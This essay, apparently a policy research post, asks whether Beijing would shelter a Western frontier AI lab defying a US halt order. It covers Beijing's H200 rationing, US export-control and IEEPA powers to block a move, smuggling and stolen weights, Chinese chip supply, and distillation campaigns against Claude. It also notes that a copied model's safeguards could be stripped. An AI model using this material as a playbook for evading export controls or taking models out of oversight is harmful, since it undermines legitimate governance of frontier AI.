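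She calls the government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced that AGI will change everything. The new Five-Year Plan tells researchers to "explore pathways" towards AGI, but its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Interest at the top is growing, however. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to perceive and act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. Many leading Chinese scientists similarly expect AGI to come from machines that learn by handling real objects, a slower route than the American one. Beijing could therefore start racing towards AGI and still see little use for a lab that worked only on software, although Chinese companies that build coding agents would immediately see a use for its engineers.

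Government priorities can also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes policy moving in cycles between control and growth as leaders revise their view of China's technological and economic strength. Leaders are now fairly confident in that strength. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), by CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a growing perception that China has become one of the world's leading AI powers. Leaders who believed this would feel less need for a foreign lab.

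But a halt order might shake their confidence, because Washington would probably be responding to something alarming a lab had built. The Cairo Review lists conditions under which Beijing might take much tighter control of its own AI companies, and suggests the most important may be evidence that an American or allied lab had crossed a dangerous threshold. The sceptics describe Beijing's priorities in 2026 well, but a halt order is one of the few events that could quickly change them.

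### What the H200 decision shows

Beijing's actions are better evidence than its official language, which can be interpreted in many ways. Graylin and Rosenwasser's main evidence that China is not sprinting is that Beijing discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chip. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, the chip that Washington had previously allowed into China, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

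Graylin and Rosenwasser published their argument on 1 July 2026, and Beijing had begun to relent by the following week. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* on 9 July that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of H200s. Buyers would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers developed better ones. Officials reportedly wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models.

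The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports (AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

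So Beijing is rationing the chip, a milder policy than the refusal Graylin and Rosenwasser described. Their conclusion still holds, because a government that put AI capability above everything else would not leave 600,000 useful chips in storage nearby while its companies paid triple for the few they could find. But a government that expected a long contest might also ration the chip, so the policy does not prove that Beijing has no interest in winning.

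Beijing's refusal of foreign chips doesn't mean it would also refuse foreign experts. When a Chinese company buys an Nvidia chip, a Chinese chipmaker may lose a sale. An American engineer who joins Alibaba takes no sales from Chinese suppliers and teaches Chinese colleagues. If Beijing keeps chips out to help Chinese industry, it has, if anything, a reason to let the engineer in.

The comparison works better for the lab as an organisation. A sheltered lab would need many chips, and Chinese companies that had spent months justifying their own orders would resent a foreign competitor that got chips first. The lab's most valuable knowledge would also stay within a team that Chinese managers did not run, so Beijing would again depend on foreigners for something important.

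When Beijing made exceptions, it let companies it had chosen bring in small numbers of a foreign product for the one job that Chinese products did badly. If it treated a fleeing lab the same way, it would admit only the specialists whom Chinese companies could not find at home.

### Hiring the people and refusing the lab

The middle position in the debate is that Beijing would refuse the lab itself but quietly let Chinese companies and universities hire selected members. This is an inference from how Beijing has handled chips and foreign research, since no Chinese official has announced such a policy. The Cairo Review offers some indirect support, reporting that Chinese policy documents stress attracting talent, reforming pay and helping people move between companies and research institutes. It takes this emphasis as a sign that Beijing knows it cannot produce frontier AI by command alone.

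For such hiring, the government would only have to issue visas, because the offers would come from a company that already had chips, customers and official approval for its models. The company could choose the people whose know-how it lacked most, probably those who had run very large training jobs, and save months of work and a great deal of computing. If a recruit performed poorly or aroused suspicion, the company could dismiss that person, and Beijing would not have to close a lab it had publicly promised to protect.

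Hiring individuals would also weaken three objections to taking in the lab. A few engineers inside a Chinese company would have less access to secrets than a whole lab with its own building, which would matter if China's security services suspected that some of them were spies. The engineers would work under rules their employer already followed, whereas Chinese AI rules might not let the lab work as it had at home. Hiring them would also give Washington weaker grounds to punish China than sheltering the lab would.

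China would lose some of the lab's value if it took only the people and spread them across several companies. Engineers who have worked together for years know whom to ask when a training run fails, and they would lose that by separating. They would also leave behind the lab's shared methods, which exist largely as internal software, test results and records of old experiments. Recruits could describe these but would have to rebuild them on different chips, with colleagues used to working differently. The work would also lose momentum, because people who had a six-month plan for a large project would instead be starting new jobs.

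The scattering could be a lasting problem, because the companies hiring the staff are fierce competitors. When Beijing tried earlier to get AI companies to pool their resources, MERICS doubted that they would set competition aside. If ByteDance hired the people who prepared the lab's training data and Alibaba hired those who ran its training, neither company would have much reason to help the other reconstruct the lab's method.

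A single company could avoid this by hiring forty people who already worked together and giving them their own chips and the freedom to direct their own work. That would recover much of the team and some of its momentum. But it would also come close to sheltering the lab under a Chinese company's name, with most of the drawbacks that quiet hiring was meant to avoid. Beijing would have to decide how large a group it could admit before Washington treated the hiring as a defection rather than a series of job offers.

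## The case that the lab could never get there

If the lab could not leave its home country, Beijing would not have to decide whether to shelter it. The fullest argument that it couldn't leave is *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by Redwood Research, a Californian nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control. The essay covers relocation to any country for any reason, but does not discuss a rival power as the destination.

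To escape American pressure for good, an AI company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. Moving only its head office would not be enough, because as long as it rented computers from Amazon or Microsoft, Washington could give its orders to them instead. Redwood Research thinks that, without a vote in Congress, the president could block the company from moving everything except its staff.

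### Chips

A lab that shipped its own chips to its own building abroad would still be exporting them, because American export law applies when a controlled item leaves the country, whether or not anyone has bought it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president add items to the controlled list through the Commerce Department without declaring an emergency. The act also lets the department change its rules without the usual public notice and comment, as it did in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

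Washington could stop chips going to China without a new rule, because exporters already need a licence to send advanced AI chips there or to supply them anywhere to a company headquartered there. Smuggling could not replace those exports. According to Redwood Research, smugglers tend to move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier lab would need millions. Those chips sit in a limited number of large data centres, where the government could easily watch them.

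Some readers of the essay doubted that Washington would use these powers, since the same administration had gone out of its way to let Nvidia sell chips to China. Redwood Research says the cases differ. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and taxes to the United States, and officials can defend them as a way of keeping the world dependent on American technology, but neither is true of a lab's departure. Washington can also stop the chip sales next year if it changes its mind, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

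That reply is persuasive, and recent policy supports it. A lab might hope to leave its chips behind and rent others abroad, and for years American law would have allowed this. The Commerce Department used to advise that remote use was not an export, and that advice covered rented computing power as well as software. A foreign data centre could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even if shipping them to that company would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

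The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, closes much of that gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies, namely those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China and Russia. A lab that moved its headquarters to Beijing would become one of these companies.

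Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a low threshold for a frontier lab. Data centres that pool their work count as one, and the rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts serving a restricted customer. Officials will review applications case by case, so a licence is possible in principle, but it is hard to imagine them granting one to a lab that had just defied a halt order.

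The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, and a lab would lose that exemption by leaving.

Washington has leverage over the supply of new chips as well as existing ones. One reader argued that over two years or more, the location of today's chips matters little because a lab would come to depend on new ones. Redwood Research points out that chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, so the government could press them to cut the lab off by threatening their access to both. The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

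The remaining option would be Chinese chips, which carry their own legal risk. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* identifies the legal basis as General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item that one knows is connected to an export violation. Washington could not enforce this inside a Beijing data centre, but an American engineer who worked there might be committing a new offence and would have another reason not to come home.

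### Money

The president's main power over the lab's money is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. An American company that wants to move abroad fits that description awkwardly. Redwood Research argues that presidents and courts have read the clause broadly, and that it would probably cover the danger of frontier AI passing out of American control. The fit would be better if the lab were going to China, because the president could name Beijing's acquisition of the technology as the threat.

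Once the emergency is in force, the president can prohibit foreign-exchange deals, the export of currency or securities, and bank transfers in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has any interest. He can also block almost any dealing in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Money that belonged only to Americans and stayed in an American bank might fall outside the Act, but it would be little use to a lab in Beijing. A move would almost certainly involve a foreign party, such as a landlord, a bank or the host government, and the president could block that transaction.

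The Act lets the president freeze property without taking ownership of it. He can confiscate property only when the United States is fighting a foreign power or has been attacked, and then only from foreigners who took part. According to Redwood Research, a president also cannot nationalise a private company without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that might have allowed it have expired. Washington could therefore stop a lab from leaving the country well before it could take the lab over.

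Congress has only a limited role. The president must consult it beforehand "in every possible instance", report to it immediately after using the powers, and report again at least every six months, but he doesn't need its approval. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but it rarely tries. Casey (2024), writing for the Congressional Research Service, found that it had not tried to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023. The first IEEPA emergency, which President Carter declared over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, was still in force at the time of the report.

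The penalties apply to more than the lab's founders, because the Act also covers attempts, conspiracies and helping someone else violate it. A civil fine can be $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a bank that wired $1 billion abroad for the lab could owe $2 billion. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Cloud companies, shippers and lawyers would have good reason to turn the lab away. Redwood Research adds that any international bank hoping to do business in the United States would have to avoid the lab too, which would make even paying salaries difficult.

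A court ruling against President Trump's use of IEEPA for tariffs has raised doubts about how much the Act allows. Redwood Research thinks the ruling would not help a departing lab, because a freeze is not a tax like a tariff but an outright restriction, which the Act has traditionally been used to impose.

### Weights

Redwood Research has a weaker case when it suggests that IEEPA could also stop a lab from sending its weights abroad. The Act bars the president from restricting the export of "information or informational materials" in any format, and lists examples such as films and CD-ROMs. Nobody knows whether model weights count. Harvard Law Review notes that the customer who sued over the June directive against Anthropic has argued that the Fable model and its answers are informational materials. The exception does not protect material controlled under two older export provisions, but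 Congress repealed both in 2018, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*. A court would have to decide what remains of that limit.

Export controls are a safer basis. Their exception is narrower, covering software that is already widely available, and a lab's secret weights would not qualify. One reader objected that American law did not control the export of weights at all, which was close to true in practice. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce removed weights from the list in November 2026, Morrison Foerster reports.

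The June directive showed that a lab gets little protection from the lack of an enforced general control on weights. Commerce was not enforcing one, but it still imposed a licence requirement on two named models by letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for blocking chip sales to China. The legal doubts in June were mostly about remote access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights themselves the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

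A similar letter would also be easier to defend if it targeted a lab bound for Beijing, because China is one of the countries that the regulation on military-intelligence users names. Mayer Brown noted that the unprecedented step in June was to apply that regulation to the whole world.

Timing could still be a problem because there is no standing control on weights, so Commerce might have to send its letter before the file left the country. A government planning a halt order would be wise to issue the order and the letter together and to cover models still in training. The letter would make it a crime to take the weights abroad, but it would not stop anyone from copying a file that fits on a small drive. This part of the argument therefore depends on the lab's security and its staff's fear of prison.

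### Staff

The government has much less legal power to stop people from leaving. IEEPA does not let the president restrict ordinary travel, including buying tickets and paying living expenses abroad. The State Department can revoke an American's passport on national security grounds, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in Haig v. Agee (1981), a case about a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's operations from abroad. A judge can also take the passport of someone awaiting trial. But these measures apply to one person at a time and require the government to know whom to stop. Many of a lab's engineers are also foreign citizens, whose passports the State Department cannot revoke.

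American law also does not generally forbid private citizens to work for a foreign company or even a foreign government, but it does restrict some kinds of work. GAO notes that the Export Control Reform Act covers "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons" as well as goods and technology. Under the resulting rules, Americans need a licence to support weapons programmes or military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia. Since October 2022 they have also needed one to help make advanced chips at certain Chinese plants.

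An American could probably take an ordinary programming job at a Chinese software company legally, but joining a fugitive lab under state protection would be much riskier, because Washington could plausibly claim that the lab's work served Chinese military intelligence. The Commerce Department could also extend the chip rule to cover training frontier models. MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban assisting forbidden research abroad, would have a similar effect.

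The Economic Espionage Act punishes people who steal trade secrets for a foreign government, but prosecutors would struggle to call it theft if the lab's own board had approved taking the secrets abroad. They would have to rely on export controls instead. The Act would be more useful against employees who took files from a lab that had obeyed the order and stayed.

Redwood Research argues that a company could not leave in secret, because the move would involve hundreds or thousands of staff and large transfers of money and equipment. It compares the likely shock to that of Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. The president would come under pressure to act within days, and a slow departure over several years would probably provoke a backlash too. Redwood does not claim that the government could stop every employee from leaving.

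This argument is convincing for a whole company but not for a small group. Researchers often change employers and countries, and the US government did not object when former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French AI company Mistral. Twenty people leaving one lab over a few months would look much the same from outside, at least until they were seen working together in Beijing. A halt order would make officials more watchful, but it would also give many researchers an innocent reason to look for work elsewhere.

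### A lab that abandons everything else

The lab might give up its American property and let its staff leave with whatever they had saved. Redwood Research considers this "cut losses and escape" plan possible but ruinous. The lab would lose its data centres, investors and banks. If it also left its weights and code behind, its staff would have to rebuild them from memory, and Redwood Research doubts they would remember enough to compete with the labs still in America. If it took the weights illegally, it would risk being found out, because a highly capable model that appeared without a long training run would look suspicious. Only a lab already extremely far ahead could withstand such losses.

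Much depends on the kind of halt. If Washington stopped only one company, its American competitors would keep working and would soon leave the exiles behind. A national halt would stop those competitors too, so the exiles could lose most of what they had and still be doing work that was illegal in the United States. Their competition would then be the Chinese labs, which would have more chips and would not have been disrupted by a move.

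Redwood Research also assumes that the lab would need to stay in business. That is reasonable for a company moving to Canada or Saudi Arabia, but a lab sheltered by a great power might not need customers or foreign investors, because the state could fund it.

### A lab based in Britain or the EU

American powers would also reach many European labs. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, Alphabet, to which Washington could give its orders. An independent lab such as Mistral would lose access to large amounts of rented computing power if it moved its headquarters to China, because the November rule applies to advanced chips wherever they are. Any American citizens on its staff would still need licences for restricted work.

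European governments have their own powers, though they would probably use them more slowly. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can block deals that give a foreign buyer control of sensitive technology, including know-how. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The EU has a common list of controlled goods and technology, but national governments issue the export licences, and EU sanctions require the agreement of all 27 members. A lab in Paris might therefore have more time to leave than one in San Francisco, but it would face the same shortage of chips in China.

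### When the destination is a rival

Redwood Research expects the US government to block a lab's move even to an allied country, but perhaps with limited measures, such as prosecuting the leaders and denying the company American cloud services, to avoid a wider quarrel. The lab might eventually negotiate a settlement and recover some of its American chips and bank accounts. If it moved to China, it could expect to lose them completely. The legal case against the lab would also be stronger, and few people in Congress would defend it. An openly planned move to China is therefore even less likely to succeed than the moves Redwood Research describes.

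Once the lab was in China, however, Washington would have fewer ways to act against it. Redwood Research argues that the United States can control a move to an ally, and cites cases in which Washington put pressure on friendly countries. Washington made international banks disclose Americans' holdings, pushed allies to enforce its chip restrictions against China, and threatened sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. Those countries depended on American markets and protection. China depends on them less, has its own banks and can pay the lab's staff in its own currency. Washington could still punish China for taking the lab in, but it could not count on getting the lab back.

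The threat of arrest would also be a much weaker deterrent, because the lab's leaders could avoid arrest by staying in China or in countries that would not hand them over. Stolen weights would be harder to trace too. Chinese companies already train large models of their own, so a startling new model from one of them would raise fewer questions than one from a small Canadian company.

Redwood Research therefore makes a strong case that a frontier lab could not move to China as a working company, with its chips, its money and most of its staff. The case rests on statutes and on a judgement about how politicians would react, since no lab has tried to leave. It is much less convincing about a few dozen people who leave separately, or about a stolen copy of the weights. If Beijing had to decide whether to shelter a Western lab, the lab would probably be a few dozen people with little or no hardware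 and perhaps a copy of the model.

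## How much capability China would gain

A few dozen fugitives might reach Beijing with a copy of the model's weights and the lab's written methods (its training code, data and experiment records). They would also bring their own judgement about what to try next. These three assets lose value at different speeds, and China can get some of each without sheltering anyone.

### How long the knowledge would keep

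The model's weights would be useful to China almost at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and computing, expects the Ascend 950DT chips that Huawei ships in 2026 to have 96 gigabytes of memory each, so 21 of them could hold a trillion-weight model. Engineers would first have to adapt the software. China could then remove the model's safeguards, use it to write code or find software flaws, and train its own models on the answers. That advantage would last until Chinese companies had an equally good model, which they would still be working on if the halt didn't apply to them.

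The weights could also make up for some of the staff who stayed behind, because labs now use their best models to do research. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half, after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic probably gave its researchers. On either estimate, a Chinese lab that used the model for its own research would get some of the same help.

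Written methods keep their value until somebody finds better ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. If he is right, a lab's methods are worth more than its chips would suggest, but they also go out of date quickly. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the figures Kaplan published for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025 all scored 0.279. The figure was 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Anyone who had copied Anthropic's methods in April would have missed whatever produced the drop to 0.225.

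Progress may have sped up further. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI already doubles the speed of Anthropic's progress. But a halt would stop that progress in the United States. The fugitives' methods would then become outdated only as fast as Chinese labs, or any American labs still working, improved on them.

Anthropic plainly thinks its methods are worth hiding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But a company has an incentive to redact too much, so the redactions are weak evidence of how many months the methods would save a competitor.

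Competitors can rediscover some methods with little computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing went into developing 36 training techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers with only eight Nvidia H100 chips could have produced about half of them. Among the techniques that needed a lot of computing, the requirement doubled every year. A fugitive lab would save its host the most computing by bringing those techniques.

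The staff's judgement should stay useful longest, because part of it is knowing which experiments to skip. Many techniques help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that tested it only in the small run would probably drop it. Someone who had seen the large run could tell the host to keep it, and that advice might stay useful for years. Nobody has measured how long such knowledge lasts.

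### How far behind China is

Analysts usually measure China's lag by counting the months between a closed model and the first open-weight model that matches it, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka published such a count in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot.

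Epoch AI has estimated the lag in general ability, and its *Open-weight models* estimates the lag in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
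|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Developers can train their models on public benchmark questions, or on similar ones, which raises the models' scores faster than their general ability. Scores on private benchmarks are probably closer to what a user would notice.

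The estimates also disagree about the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the Artificial Analysis index, shows the lag peaking near 10 months in December 2024, around the release of DeepSeek V3, and then shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months. The LessWrong post puts the smallest lag in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its next model, R1. One strong release can move these figures by months, so it would be unwise to base a policy on the difference between a lag of 3 months and one of 5.

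Open-weight models are only a proxy for the capability China already has, because its companies also have closed and unreleased models. They are a better measure of what Russia has. Russian engineers can already download Kimi, so a fugitive lab would give Russia only the capability the lab had beyond the best open-weight model.

### Why the public gap may understate the prize

All these comparisons use publicly available models, but Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had far more powerful unreleased ones. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by 机器之心, Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and the unreleased November model scored 186.3.

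At the pace of earlier models, that difference of 6.9 points would be about two or three months' progress. Anthropic's released Fable models gained 4.7 points between June and August, and at that rate a gain of 6.9 points would take about three months. Its unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, and at that rate it would take about two. Adding this to Raschka's three months suggests that Anthropic's best internal model is five or six months ahead of the best open Chinese one. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true lead over China could be smaller.

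AI models now improve a lot in a few months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead means handling tasks nearly twice as long, and a six-month lead means handling tasks more than three times as long.

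The gap has also been measured while Chinese developers can see what the best American models do, learn from the outputs, and drop approaches that someone else has shown to be inferior. If every American lab stopped, Chinese developers would have to find the next steps themselves, and the last few months of the gap might take longer to close than the earlier ones did.

However, a model that trails by half a year can already do a great deal, and Beijing does not need a fugitive lab to get one. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a successor to the Chinese open model released during the June episode, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

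### China's chips

The arrivals would need AI chips to make anything new, and China is short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half will be 950PRs, whose slower memory suits them to one stage of running finished models. About 430,000 will be older 910Cs, which will use up Huawei's remaining stock of foreign memory. Only about 320,000 will be 950DTs, the version with the fastest memory, which Huawei planned to release in the last quarter of the year.

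On paper, Huawei's 2026 output equals 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's own 2026 output equals about 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent under Epoch AI's most generous assumptions. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had earlier calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would produce about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

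High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside a processor, is the main constraint on Chinese AI chip production. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Huawei's processors, but Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

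Other suppliers add some capacity. JP Morgan analysts, cited by 3DTested, expected Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, to have 300,000 to 350,000 chips made in 2026. China also has foreign chips from earlier years, including an estimated one million H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers. But the H20 is a deliberately weakened chip, and a million of them have less arithmetic power than 170,000 H100s. Beijing has so far let in tens of thousands of the H200s.

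### A frontier training run on Chinese chips

Whether this is enough depends on how much computing it takes to train a frontier model. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher.

The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number the whole cluster performs each second. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and each delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

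10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

That speed is roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. Its peak is about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of the peak is a reasonable assumption. The H200 has the same peak.

Epoch AI lists the Ascend 950DT's peak speed as 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, about half the H100's. The table assumes that the chip runs at half its 8-bit speed with 16-bit numbers, as AI chips commonly do. The 20 percent rows allow for Huawei's less mature software.

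| Cluster | Precision | Share of peak speed | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s or H200s | 16-bit | 40% | 29 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | 8-bit | 40% | 29 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | 8-bit | 20% | 58 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | 16-bit | 20% | 116 days |
| 10,000 H200s | 16-bit | 40% | 289 days |

China could carry out a run of this size on its own chips in one to four months. The run would use nearly a third of the 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2026, but only about 6 percent of the company's total output measured in H100 equivalents. The 10,000 H200s that a large Chinese internet company might own would take most of a year to do the same run.

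The calculation assumes that the chips work together, and getting them to do so is harder than buying them. The largest system that Huawei planned to ship in 2026 links 8,192 chips, so engineers would have to spread the run across 13 systems, with slower connections between systems than within them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the run failed even with help from Huawei engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek then went back to using Nvidia chips. The fugitives would be little help, because they would know American chips and the software written for them.

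backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, points out that Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that the company's next big run will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which would take the same 100,000 Ascend chips more than 14 months at their best speed in the table.

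### Experiments and users

Frontier labs use only part of their compute for final training runs. They also need it to test ideas, most of which fail, and to generate practice data for reinforcement learning. For this reason, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though single runs are smaller than people thought.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

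Assuming an H100's worth of computing costs $2 to $3 an hour, $10 billion would keep the equivalent of 1.5 to 2.3 million H100s running for three months. That is about twice Huawei's output for all of 2026. If half of that computing goes to research, a host would need 150,000 to 230,000 Ascend 950DTs, or roughly half to three-quarters of the year's supply, to give the fugitives even a tenth of Anthropic's research compute.

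Tadepalli's post offers a way to estimate how much a shortage would slow them down. He borrows a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same labour and a tenth of the compute, the lab would progress at about 35 percent of its former speed. The model's exponents are rough guesses, and a state that cared enough could provide more compute. But not all of the lab's staff would move, and with a tenth of the labour as well, progress in the model falls to a tenth of its former speed.

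The more useful comparison for Beijing is with what Chinese researchers would do with the same chips. If the newcomers joined a Chinese lab with fixed compute and added 10 percent to its effective research labour, the model implies that the lab's progress would speed up by about 5 percent. If they were good enough to double that labour, progress would speed up by about 46 percent. These figures exclude the one-time benefit of learning the newcomers' secrets, which could be larger than either gain.

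Serving users would further strain the chip supply. Although a state-funded lab could operate without customers, Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese AI companies need them, and already use their chips to serve hundreds of millions of people. Any chips given to the newcomers would have to be diverted from other uses, and many of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 are not well suited to training.

### Cheaper ways to get the same knowledge

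The lab's value to Beijing would also depend on what China could get without it. One option is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

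Anthropic is a competitor and had a commercial and political interest in making these allegations. If they are accurate, the method is extremely cheap. The whole campaign would have cost $1.6 million at ten cents an exchange, which is probably an overestimate. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, and a fugitive lab would need longer than that just to set up.

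However, distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing how its makers built it. It also works only on models that outsiders can use, so nobody in China can distil one that Anthropic has never released. If a halt order made American labs switch off their public models as well as stop training, Chinese companies would lose this source completely, and a copy of the weights would then be most valuable.

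Theft can give China technology that distillation cannot. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still employed by Google, Ding was also founding an AI company in China, and he told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

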